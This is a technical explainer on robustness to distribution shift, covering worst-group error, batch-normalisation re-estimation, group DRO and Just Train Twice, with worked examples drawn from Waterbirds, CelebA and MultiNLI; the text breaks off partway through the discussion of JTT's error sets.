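# Upweighting misclassified examples and re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics for robustness to distribution shift

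## Worst-group error, distribution shift and batch normalisation

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a written comment, one label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one kind of input. A common example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with pasted-in backgrounds. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary image network to tell the waterbirds from the landbirds. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds pictured against land was only 72.6%. Nearly all waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, so the network could label most of them correctly from the background alone.

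This is one case of distribution shift, a difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Two remedies require few extra resources. One gives more weight in training to the examples that a first model misclassifies, as in JTT (Just Train Twice). The other keeps the trained weights fixed and recomputes the means and variances stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers on the new data.

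### Average error and worst-group error

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the model with parameters $\theta$ predicts badly, ERM looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1; \theta) + \ell(x_2, y_2; \theta) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n; \theta)}{n}.$$

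Every example counts equally here, so a type of example that makes up 1% of the data has about 1% of the say.

Worst-group error starts from a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$ that somebody has defined beforehand. A group is often one combination of a label and another attribute, for instance "waterbird, land background". The measure is the error rate on the group where the model does worst:

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\middle|\; g\right],$$

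where $f_\theta(x)$ is the predicted label and the bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Worst-group accuracy is one minus this number.

Waterbirds has four groups. The table gives image counts from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on robustness without group labels, and the accuracies of the ERM network that Liu and colleagues trained.

| Group | Training images | Test images | ERM test accuracy |
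|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3% |

Weighting the accuracies in the table by each group's share of the training set reproduces the 97.3% average. Weighting them by the test set's proportions would give about 86%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, uses the training-set weights for its reported average. Its test set spreads each bird type evenly over both backgrounds to provide enough rare cases to measure.

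Worst-group accuracy also depends on the details of training. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network until it fitted every training image and got the same average, 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Searching over the stopping time and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely) raised this to 63.7%. Liu and colleagues also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and reached 72.6%. These two tuned runs of nominally the same baseline differ by about nine points, which is as much as some methods gain, so readers need to know how an ERM baseline was trained to interpret an improvement over it.

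### Kinds of shift

Under subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. For example, a model that labels satellite images might be trained mostly on scenes from Europe, then used equally often on scenes from Europe and Africa. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes this from domain generalisation, where the test domains do not appear in the training data.

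Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If $p_s$ is the training (source) distribution and $p_t$ is the new (target) distribution, then $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$ and $p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. For example, when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the images look different, but the same signs still indicate the same disease.

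Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes. For example, if a flu classifier is trained on summer patients and used in winter, a far larger share of the patients will have flu. The usual definition also requires the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same.

Real cases rarely fit only one definition. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the shift from Waterbirds' training data to its test data as a change in both the pairing of bird and background and the proportions of the two bird classes. But by the counts above, waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 22% of the test images, so nearly all of the change is in the pairing.

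Under covariate shift, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, but the relation between the label and part of the input can still change. In Waterbirds, the full image still shows which bird it contains, so the label given the full image is unchanged, but 85% of training images with water in the background show a waterbird, compared with 22% of such test images. A network that relies on the background therefore uses a relation that no longer holds. A link between an attribute and the label that holds in most training data but need not hold in use is called a spurious correlation.

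### The datasets

CelebA is one of three other datasets with known groups that recur in the work on reweighting. It contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify whether the hair is blond, and the groups are defined by hair colour and gender. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Liu and colleagues measured 95.6% average accuracy for ERM but 47.2% on blond men, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the accuracy on that group is imprecise. For a similar ERM result, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points.

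MultiNLI is a text dataset of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers used negation in many of the contradictions they wrote, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are correlated with that label. The 206,175 training examples fall into six groups, according to their label and whether they contain one of those words. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 examples. In Liu and colleagues' run, ERM reached 80.4% accuracy on that group but 67.9% on neutral pairs with negation, so the rarest group is not always the hardest, although rarity and difficulty often go together.

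CivilComments-WILDS is the *WILDS* benchmark's version of a comment-moderation dataset. Each comment is labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the second attribute is which of eight identities it mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM had 92.6% average accuracy and 57.4% accuracy on its worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians.

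The work on batch normalisation mostly uses corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. They built CIFAR-10-C in the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A corrupted photograph keeps its label, so these benchmarks are examples of covariate shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to test on the corruptions and not to train on them.

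Some corruptions are harder than others, and the standard score, mean corruption error (mCE), corrects for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep image network. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c,$$

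and the convention is to write the result as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, lower is better, and a model that does worse than AlexNet can exceed 100. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as the usual baseline, scores 76.7. That does not mean that it gets 76.7% of the corrupted images wrong: Schneider and colleagues put its plain accuracy on ImageNet-C at 39.2%, an error rate of about 61%.

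Unlike worst-group error, mCE is an average, so a method can lower it while raising the error on fog if it reduces the error on noise enough. An improvement in mCE on ImageNet-C therefore cannot substitute for an improvement in worst-group error on Waterbirds, or vice versa.

### How a batch-normalisation layer works

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation to speed up the training of deep networks. A convolutional network, the most common kind in the image experiments here, turns a picture into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that measure how strongly some pattern occurs at each position. A batch-normalisation layer puts every channel on a standard scale before passing it on.

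During training the network processes images in small batches. For a batch of $N$ images and a channel of height $H$ and width $W$, the layer first computes the mean and variance of all the channel's activations in the batch:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} x_{nhw}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(x_{nhw} - \mu\right)^2.$$

It then standardises each activation, and finally rescales and shifts the result:

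$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, one pair per channel, along with its other weights, so it can still give a channel a different scale where that helps.

After training, the layer instead uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ that represent the whole training set. Ioffe and Szegedy did this so that the output for an image would depend only on that image, not on the others in its batch. These values are usually running averages of the batch means and variances, updated during training and frozen at the end. The layer then applies one fixed linear function to each channel.

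The frozen values suit new data only if the activations keep roughly the mean and variance they had in training. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images, and fog reduces these to 1 and 0.5. The layer still subtracts 4 and divides by 2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, its output now has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, but the next layer's weights were fitted to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In many networks the next operation sets negative numbers to zero, which removes almost all of this channel's signal because zero is six standard deviations above the new mean. Later layers normalise what remains with their own outdated values, so the errors can build up with depth.

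Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, looked for this effect in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10-C. With the stored statistics, corrupted images produced activations outside the range covered in training. The network's Brier score, the squared distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct answers, tended to be worse when activations in the last hidden layer were further from those in training. This is a correlation across corruptions, and heavier corruption also destroys information in the image, so we cannot infer from it how much of the damage comes from the statistics alone. A more direct test is to replace the statistics and measure again.

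### What reweighting and BN adaptation change

Reweighting changes the training objective. It gives each example a weight $w_i$ and minimises

$$J_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

or, to much the same end, draws examples in proportion to their weights. ERM is the case where all the weights are 1. Methods in this family differ mainly in where the weights come from: known group labels, for example, or a first model's mistakes.

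Sagawa and colleagues note that minimising the weighted loss on one distribution is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on another, in which each example's probability is scaled by its weight. If the groups stay the same and only their proportions change, suitable weights make the training mixture match the new one. For example, matching a distribution in which the four Waterbirds groups are equally common requires giving each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land. However, the weights $w_i$ cannot make up for kinds of example that the training set lacks, such as foggy photographs.

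After training, BN adaptation runs unlabelled inputs from the new distribution through the network and replaces the stored means and variances with those computed from these inputs. All the weights, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$, stay the same. In the fog example, the layer would subtract 1 and divide by 0.5, and the next layer would again receive numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Schneider and colleagues state that for this to fully correct a covariate shift, the shift must alter only the means and variances of the activations. Whether a real shift comes close to meeting this condition has to be tested by experiment. The method also uses a single mean and variance per channel for all the new inputs, so it cannot treat a rare group separately.

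Each method therefore suits the kind of shift that the other handles badly. Reweighting requires labelled training data, another training run and usually some group labels for choosing its settings. BN adaptation requires a network with batch-normalisation layers and enough new inputs to estimate a mean and a variance before making a prediction.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength, and readers can easily mistake a result about one kind of claim for a result about another.

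Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for group DRO, which trains a model to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses. Such a guarantee means that training will reach, or come close to, the best value of its own objective. The expected distance from the optimum after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, roughly a bowl with no separate dips where the optimiser could get stuck. Deep networks, which the paper uses in its experiments, do not have such losses. Even if training did converge, it would minimise the loss only on a finite set of training examples, which does not guarantee a low loss on new ones.

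Generalisation is the step from low training loss on a group to low loss on fresh examples of the same group. The quantity at issue is the worst-group generalisation gap,

$$\delta = \mathcal{R}(\theta) - \hat{\mathcal{R}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest of the groups' expected losses and $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the largest of their average losses on the training data. A guarantee of this kind would bound $\delta$. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence shows how large the gap can be: on Waterbirds it classified every training image correctly in every group, and then got 40% of the worst group wrong on the test set. Its average accuracy fell by less than three points between the two. For that network, success on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land said next to nothing about other waterbirds on land.

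Someone who wants to deploy a classifier usually hopes for a stronger guarantee, a bound on its error under a new distribution for which nobody has collected labels. Perfect optimisation and generalisation within every training group would not provide this bound, because both concern distributions that the training data represent. Unlabelled inputs show how $p(x)$ has changed but not whether $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too; covariate shift assumes by definition that it has not. A similar problem arises in a familiar dataset without group labels, because calculating worst-group error requires knowing which examples belong to each group $g$ in order to average over them.

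## Group DRO: reweighting when the groups are known

A developer who knows the group of every training example can correct the groups' proportions directly. The method comes from statistics, where its name is importance weighting. Under covariate shift, as long as the training density $p_s$ is positive wherever the new density $p_t$ is,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\right],$$

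so a weighted average over the old data estimates the loss on the new data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this ratio is the best weight, given enough data, when the model is misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and label. If some setting does reproduce it, equal weights are best. A model that can be right everywhere does not have to choose where to be right, and this matters later for large networks.

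With groups, the same idea becomes simple arithmetic. Let there be $K$ groups, with $n_k$ training examples in group $k$, and give each example in group $k$ the weight $1/(K n_k)$. The weighted loss is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k} \frac{1}{K n_k}\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{L}_k(\theta), \qquad \hat{L}_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

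The $n_k$ examples in a group have a total weight of $1/K$, regardless of $n_k$. The right-hand side is the balanced risk, the loss on a population in which all groups are equally common.

Weighting the groups equally makes the risk estimate less precise. On Waterbirds, a quarter of the objective depends on the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 4,795 weighted images estimate the balanced risk about as precisely as 652 equally weighted ones would. A balanced average can also hide a high loss in one group. Four groups with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 have the same balanced risk as four groups with a loss of 0.4 each.

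### Minimising the largest loss

Group DRO minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_{k} \hat{L}_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \hat{L}_k(\theta),$$

where the $q_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms agree because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on that term reaches it. Each choice of $q$ is also a possible mixture of the groups. If no group's expected loss is above 0.3, the model's expected loss is at most 0.3 under every mixture, so the developer does not have to guess the proportions the model will meet in use. This is exactly the case of subpopulation shift.

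Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights will give the same solution as group DRO. This can fail when the loss is not convex. In their counterexample with two data points, one setting of the parameter keeps the loss on both points to at most 0.6, but minimising the weighted sum gives a loss of 1.0 on one of the points for any choice of weights. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem, so group DRO adjusts the weights during training.

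### Two updates by hand

The training loop in the conference version of the paper (2020) repeats four operations:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's new weight.

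Practical code works on small batches of examples. In one public implementation, *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO*, the groups start with equal weights, and every batch updates all of them at once before the model takes its own step:

$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k \exp(\eta_q \hat{L}_k)}{\sum_{j} q_j \exp(\eta_q \hat{L}_j)},$$

with $\hat{L}_k$ now computed on the batch. The table follows this rule for two updates. The losses are invented, and the step size is 1 to make the changes easy to see.

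| Group | Starting weight | Loss 1 | Weight × exp(loss) | New weight | Loss 2 | Weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.145 | 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.103 |
| Landbird on water | 0.250 | 0.6 | 0.456 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.230 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.250 | 1.2 | 0.830 | 0.437 | 0.7 | 0.880 | 0.512 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.4 | 0.265 | 0.154 |
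| Sum | 1 | | 1.899 | 1 | | 1.718 | 1 |

After the first weight update, waterbirds on land account for 71% of the weighted loss that the model's next step reduces. With the same losses, they would account for 8% under ERM, where their weight is their 1.2% share of the data. The model's step lowers their loss from 1.2 to 0.7 and slightly raises the loss on two other groups. Their weight rises again in the second update because their loss is still the highest of the four.

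Each update multiplies the previous weights, so if the groups start with equal weights, each group's weight stays proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of its losses so far. A group that was hard early on therefore keeps some of its extra weight after the model has learned it. An earlier algorithm for group DRO chose the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually, and its training time is within 5% of that of ordinary training for the same number of epochs (passes through the data).

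### The convergence result

The theorem covers the single-example loop. It assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and lies between 0 and $B_\ell$, that its slope is at most $B_\nabla$, and that the parameter vector has length at most $B_\Theta$. Take the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which its largest group loss exceeds the smallest achievable value. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

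$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2K\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log K\right)}{T}}.$$

The bound shrinks at the rate $O(T^{-1/2})$, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

The factor $K$ outside the root makes the bound loose when there are many groups. The bound implies a sample requirement of order $K^2 \log K/\epsilon^2$ for an error of $\epsilon$, which *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduces to $K \log K/\epsilon^2$. Going from 4 groups to 16 multiplies the older requirement by 32 and the newer one by 8. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) proves that the requirement must grow at least in proportion to $K$, which leaves little room for improvement. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible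 Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same near-optimal rate when the number of available examples varies between training steps. All these upper bounds assume convexity.

The theorem is a guarantee in the convergence sense. For a convex model, it would also apply to generalisation if every step used a fresh example, because the objective would then be the expected loss on each group. But when the loop picks each of the four groups equally often, the 56 waterbirds on land run out after about 224 steps. At $T = 224$, the $\log K$ term alone makes the bound about $2B_\ell$, which is uninformative because $\varepsilon_T$ can never exceed $B_\ell$. Since the theorem does not cover deep networks, the evidence that the algorithm works for them comes from experiments.

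### Why group DRO needed regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They compared ERM with group DRO under three regimes:

- Standard training, with the usual settings and enough epochs to fit the training data: 300 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
- A strong $L_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss and so discourages large parameters. The usual value for ResNet-50 is $\lambda = 0.0001$. They raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.
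- Early stopping, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT.

The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Regime | Dataset | ERM worst group, training | ERM worst group, test | Group DRO worst group, training | Group DRO worst group, test | Average test, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
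| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong $L_2$ | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| Strong $L_2$ | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

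Under standard training, ERM and group DRO both reach at least 99% training accuracy on every group. A network that fits every training example has a loss close to zero on all groups, so neither the average loss nor the maximum group loss distinguishes one such network from another. Accordingly, group DRO gains almost nothing on the test sets of CelebA and MultiNLI. The paper's text describes Waterbirds in the same way, but group DRO is 17 points ahead there in the paper's own results. Random variation in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain this gap, since it adds a standard deviation of only about two points to each result. The claim that unregularised group DRO is no better than ERM therefore fits two of the three datasets.

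Regularisation without group DRO lowers worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group test accuracy falls from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A network that cannot fit every example must make some mistakes, and mistakes on rare groups add least to the average loss. Group DRO counters this by giving more weight to groups with high loss. With the strong penalty, it keeps worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds at 97.5%, and much of that carries over to the test set because the penalty also narrows the generalisation gap. The gain therefore comes from combining group DRO with regularisation. The type of regularisation also matters. For BERT, penalties from 0.01 to 10 left worst-group accuracy about the same or lower, and only early stopping helped.

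The penalty did not narrow the gap equally for all groups. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy still fell by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest group, against 1.0 point on the largest. To allow for this, the researchers added a term to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \left\{\hat{L}_k(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right\}.$$

With $C = 2$, the value that did best on the Waterbirds validation data, the extra term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss lower. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With $C = 4$, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse. The term is a rule of thumb modelled on generalisation bounds, and no one has proved that it matches the true gap for a neural network.

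### Group DRO against balanced weights

Most of this improvement does not require a changing set of weights. In a broader search over penalties and stopping times, Sagawa and colleagues also trained a balanced model, which draws from every group equally often. These are its worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
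|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieves about seven-eighths of group DRO's gain over ERM. The remaining gaps of 3.4 and 5.6 points are not large relative to the standard deviations, and group DRO also had the adjustment $C$ to tune. The evidence for group DRO is stronger on MultiNLI, where it leads by 13 points. Balanced sampling appears to overemphasise the rare group in that dataset, reaching a very low training loss on it at the expense of the others. Group DRO would reduce that group's weight once its loss fell below the others'.

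*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists these scores, 91.4% and 88.9%, as baselines for methods that train with group labels. Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound for methods such as JTT that train without group labels.

### Costs

In the same search, average accuracy fell from 97.0% under ERM to 93.5% under group DRO on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA, and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. If waterbirds on land were ERM's worst group and new data had the same group proportions as the training data, a model trained with group DRO would misclassify three or four fewer waterbirds on land per thousand Waterbirds images, but 35 more images in total. The case for group DRO is stronger if the rare group becomes common or if errors on it are especially harmful.

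Zhang and colleagues warn that minimising the maximum group loss can also let a single outlier group with a very high loss dominate training while the model neglects the others. This could happen if, for instance, many of the group's labels are wrong. They propose minimising the average of the $k$ largest group losses instead, which reduces the outlier's influence but no longer directly controls the loss of the worst group.

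Someone must also choose the groups before training, and the objective does not protect a group that nobody defined. The choice need not be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the gender label and added four attributes, such as eyeglasses, that were not part of the known spurious correlation, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the result shows that group DRO can work with a good substitute for a missing attribute, but it is little evidence of how the method performs without one. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that splitting the data for each additional spurious correlation makes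 the groups smaller, and that a few examples represent the variety within a group poorly even when they carry a high weight.

Rare groups also make tuning harder. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could spread backgrounds evenly in the validation set, as in the test set. They expect tuning to be noisier without this balance. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and four other correction methods with little data and with the spurious correlation also present in the validation set. They found that the validation set then held too few minority examples to choose a model or its settings reliably.

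Group DRO's largest expense is usually labelling every training example with its group. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a network's decisions, but the tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Manual labelling is slow, and Liu and colleagues point out that annotators of the toxic-comment data would have to read each comment and mark every demographic identity it mentions.

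## Just Train Twice: upweighting what a first model gets wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. JTT instead upweights the training examples that an ordinary model misclassifies after a short training run. Such a model misclassifies rare groups far more often than common ones, so its errors roughly indicate which examples need extra weight. JTT still needs group labels to choose its settings, but only for a validation set, which in Liu and colleagues' experiments is two to ten times smaller than the training set.

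### The algorithm

JTT adds two settings to those of ordinary training: the number of epochs $T$ for the first model and the upweight factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model on the training set with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Run this model on the same training set and collect the error set $E$, which contains every example that it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
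4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM, and keep only this one.

Step 2 compares the first model's predictions with the class labels, which the training set already has, so it requires no knowledge of the groups. The second model minimises a weighted loss in which example $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if the first model misclassifies example } i, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

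With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$ this is ERM again. The best settings in Liu and colleagues' search differed widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Epochs $T$ for the first model | Upweight factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 2 | 6 |

Both models have the same architecture, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. On the image datasets, they also use the same learning rate and $L_2$ penalty. On the text datasets, JTT did best when the two models used different optimisers.

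### Why the first model has to stop early

A network as large as ResNet-50 can fit every training image if trained for long enough, as Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network did on Waterbirds when they trained it to convergence. The error set is then empty, and the second run is plain ERM. The ERM network that they stopped after one epoch misclassified 52 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

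Stopping too early makes the error set less informative. The one-epoch network had a training accuracy of 86.2%, so it misclassified about 660 images, of which 52 were waterbirds on land. The worst group would make up only 8% of an error set built from that network, compared with 19% of the one Liu and colleagues obtained. They varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and dropped when $T$ was much smaller or larger.

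On Waterbirds, JTT's learning rate was 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that the same search chose for ERM, and its $L_2$ penalty was 1, 10,000 times the usual value. Each epoch therefore changed the network much less than an epoch of ordinary training would have, so 60 epochs was still early. The right $T$ depends on these other settings, so a developer cannot carry it over from one dataset or training recipe to another.

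### Learning from Failure

Early stopping helps only if the network learns the spurious correlation before it learns the rest. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) examined when this happens. One of their datasets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in 99% of its training images. A network trained to recognise the digits was 50.3% accurate on test images where colour and digit were unrelated. The same kind of network reached 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour instead, the correlation did almost no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. Nam and colleagues concluded that a correlated attribute misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the label.

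The training losses also differed. When the correlation was harmful, the loss on images that followed it quickly fell to near zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only once the other loss was near zero. While the two losses were far apart, a high loss was a good sign that an example went against the correlation. When the correlation was harmless, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

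Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), uses this difference by training two networks side by side. The first, $f_B$, is biased on purpose. It minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p_y^{\,q}$ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. With $q = 0.5$, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one at 0.1 keeps 32%. The biased network therefore concentrates on what it finds easy and neglects the exceptions.

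The second network, $f_D$, trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each example has the weight

$$W(x,y) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

Suppose an image shows a waterbird on land, and the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 while the second network gives it 0.6. The losses are 2.30 and 0.51, so the weight is 0.82. For a landbird on land with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09. The waterbird image counts about nine times as much as the landbird image. Both networks keep learning, so LfF recomputes the weights for every batch.

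On Colored MNIST, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, slightly above the 71.3% that group DRO reached with labels for the colours. This gain depended on deliberately biasing the first network. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network reached only 49.9%, no better than standard training. The ordinary network had partly learned the digits too, so its losses no longer separated the exceptions from the rest.

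JTT also trains its first model with ordinary cross-entropy, but it limits what that model can learn beyond the correlation by stopping training early and, on the image datasets, using a strong penalty. It computes the weights only once. In both methods, the first model's errors reveal little about the groups if the spurious attribute is about as hard to learn as the label.

### What the Waterbirds error set contains

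To check which examples JTT upweights, Liu and colleagues compared the error sets with the true group labels. They reported three figures for the worst group on Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land:

- The group makes up 1.2% of the training data.
- Its recall, the share of the group that ends up in the error set, is 87.5%.
- Its precision, the share of the error set that belongs to the group, is 19.1%.

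A recall of 87.5% means the error set contains 49 of the 56 images. If those 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set has about 257 images, or 5.4% of the training data.

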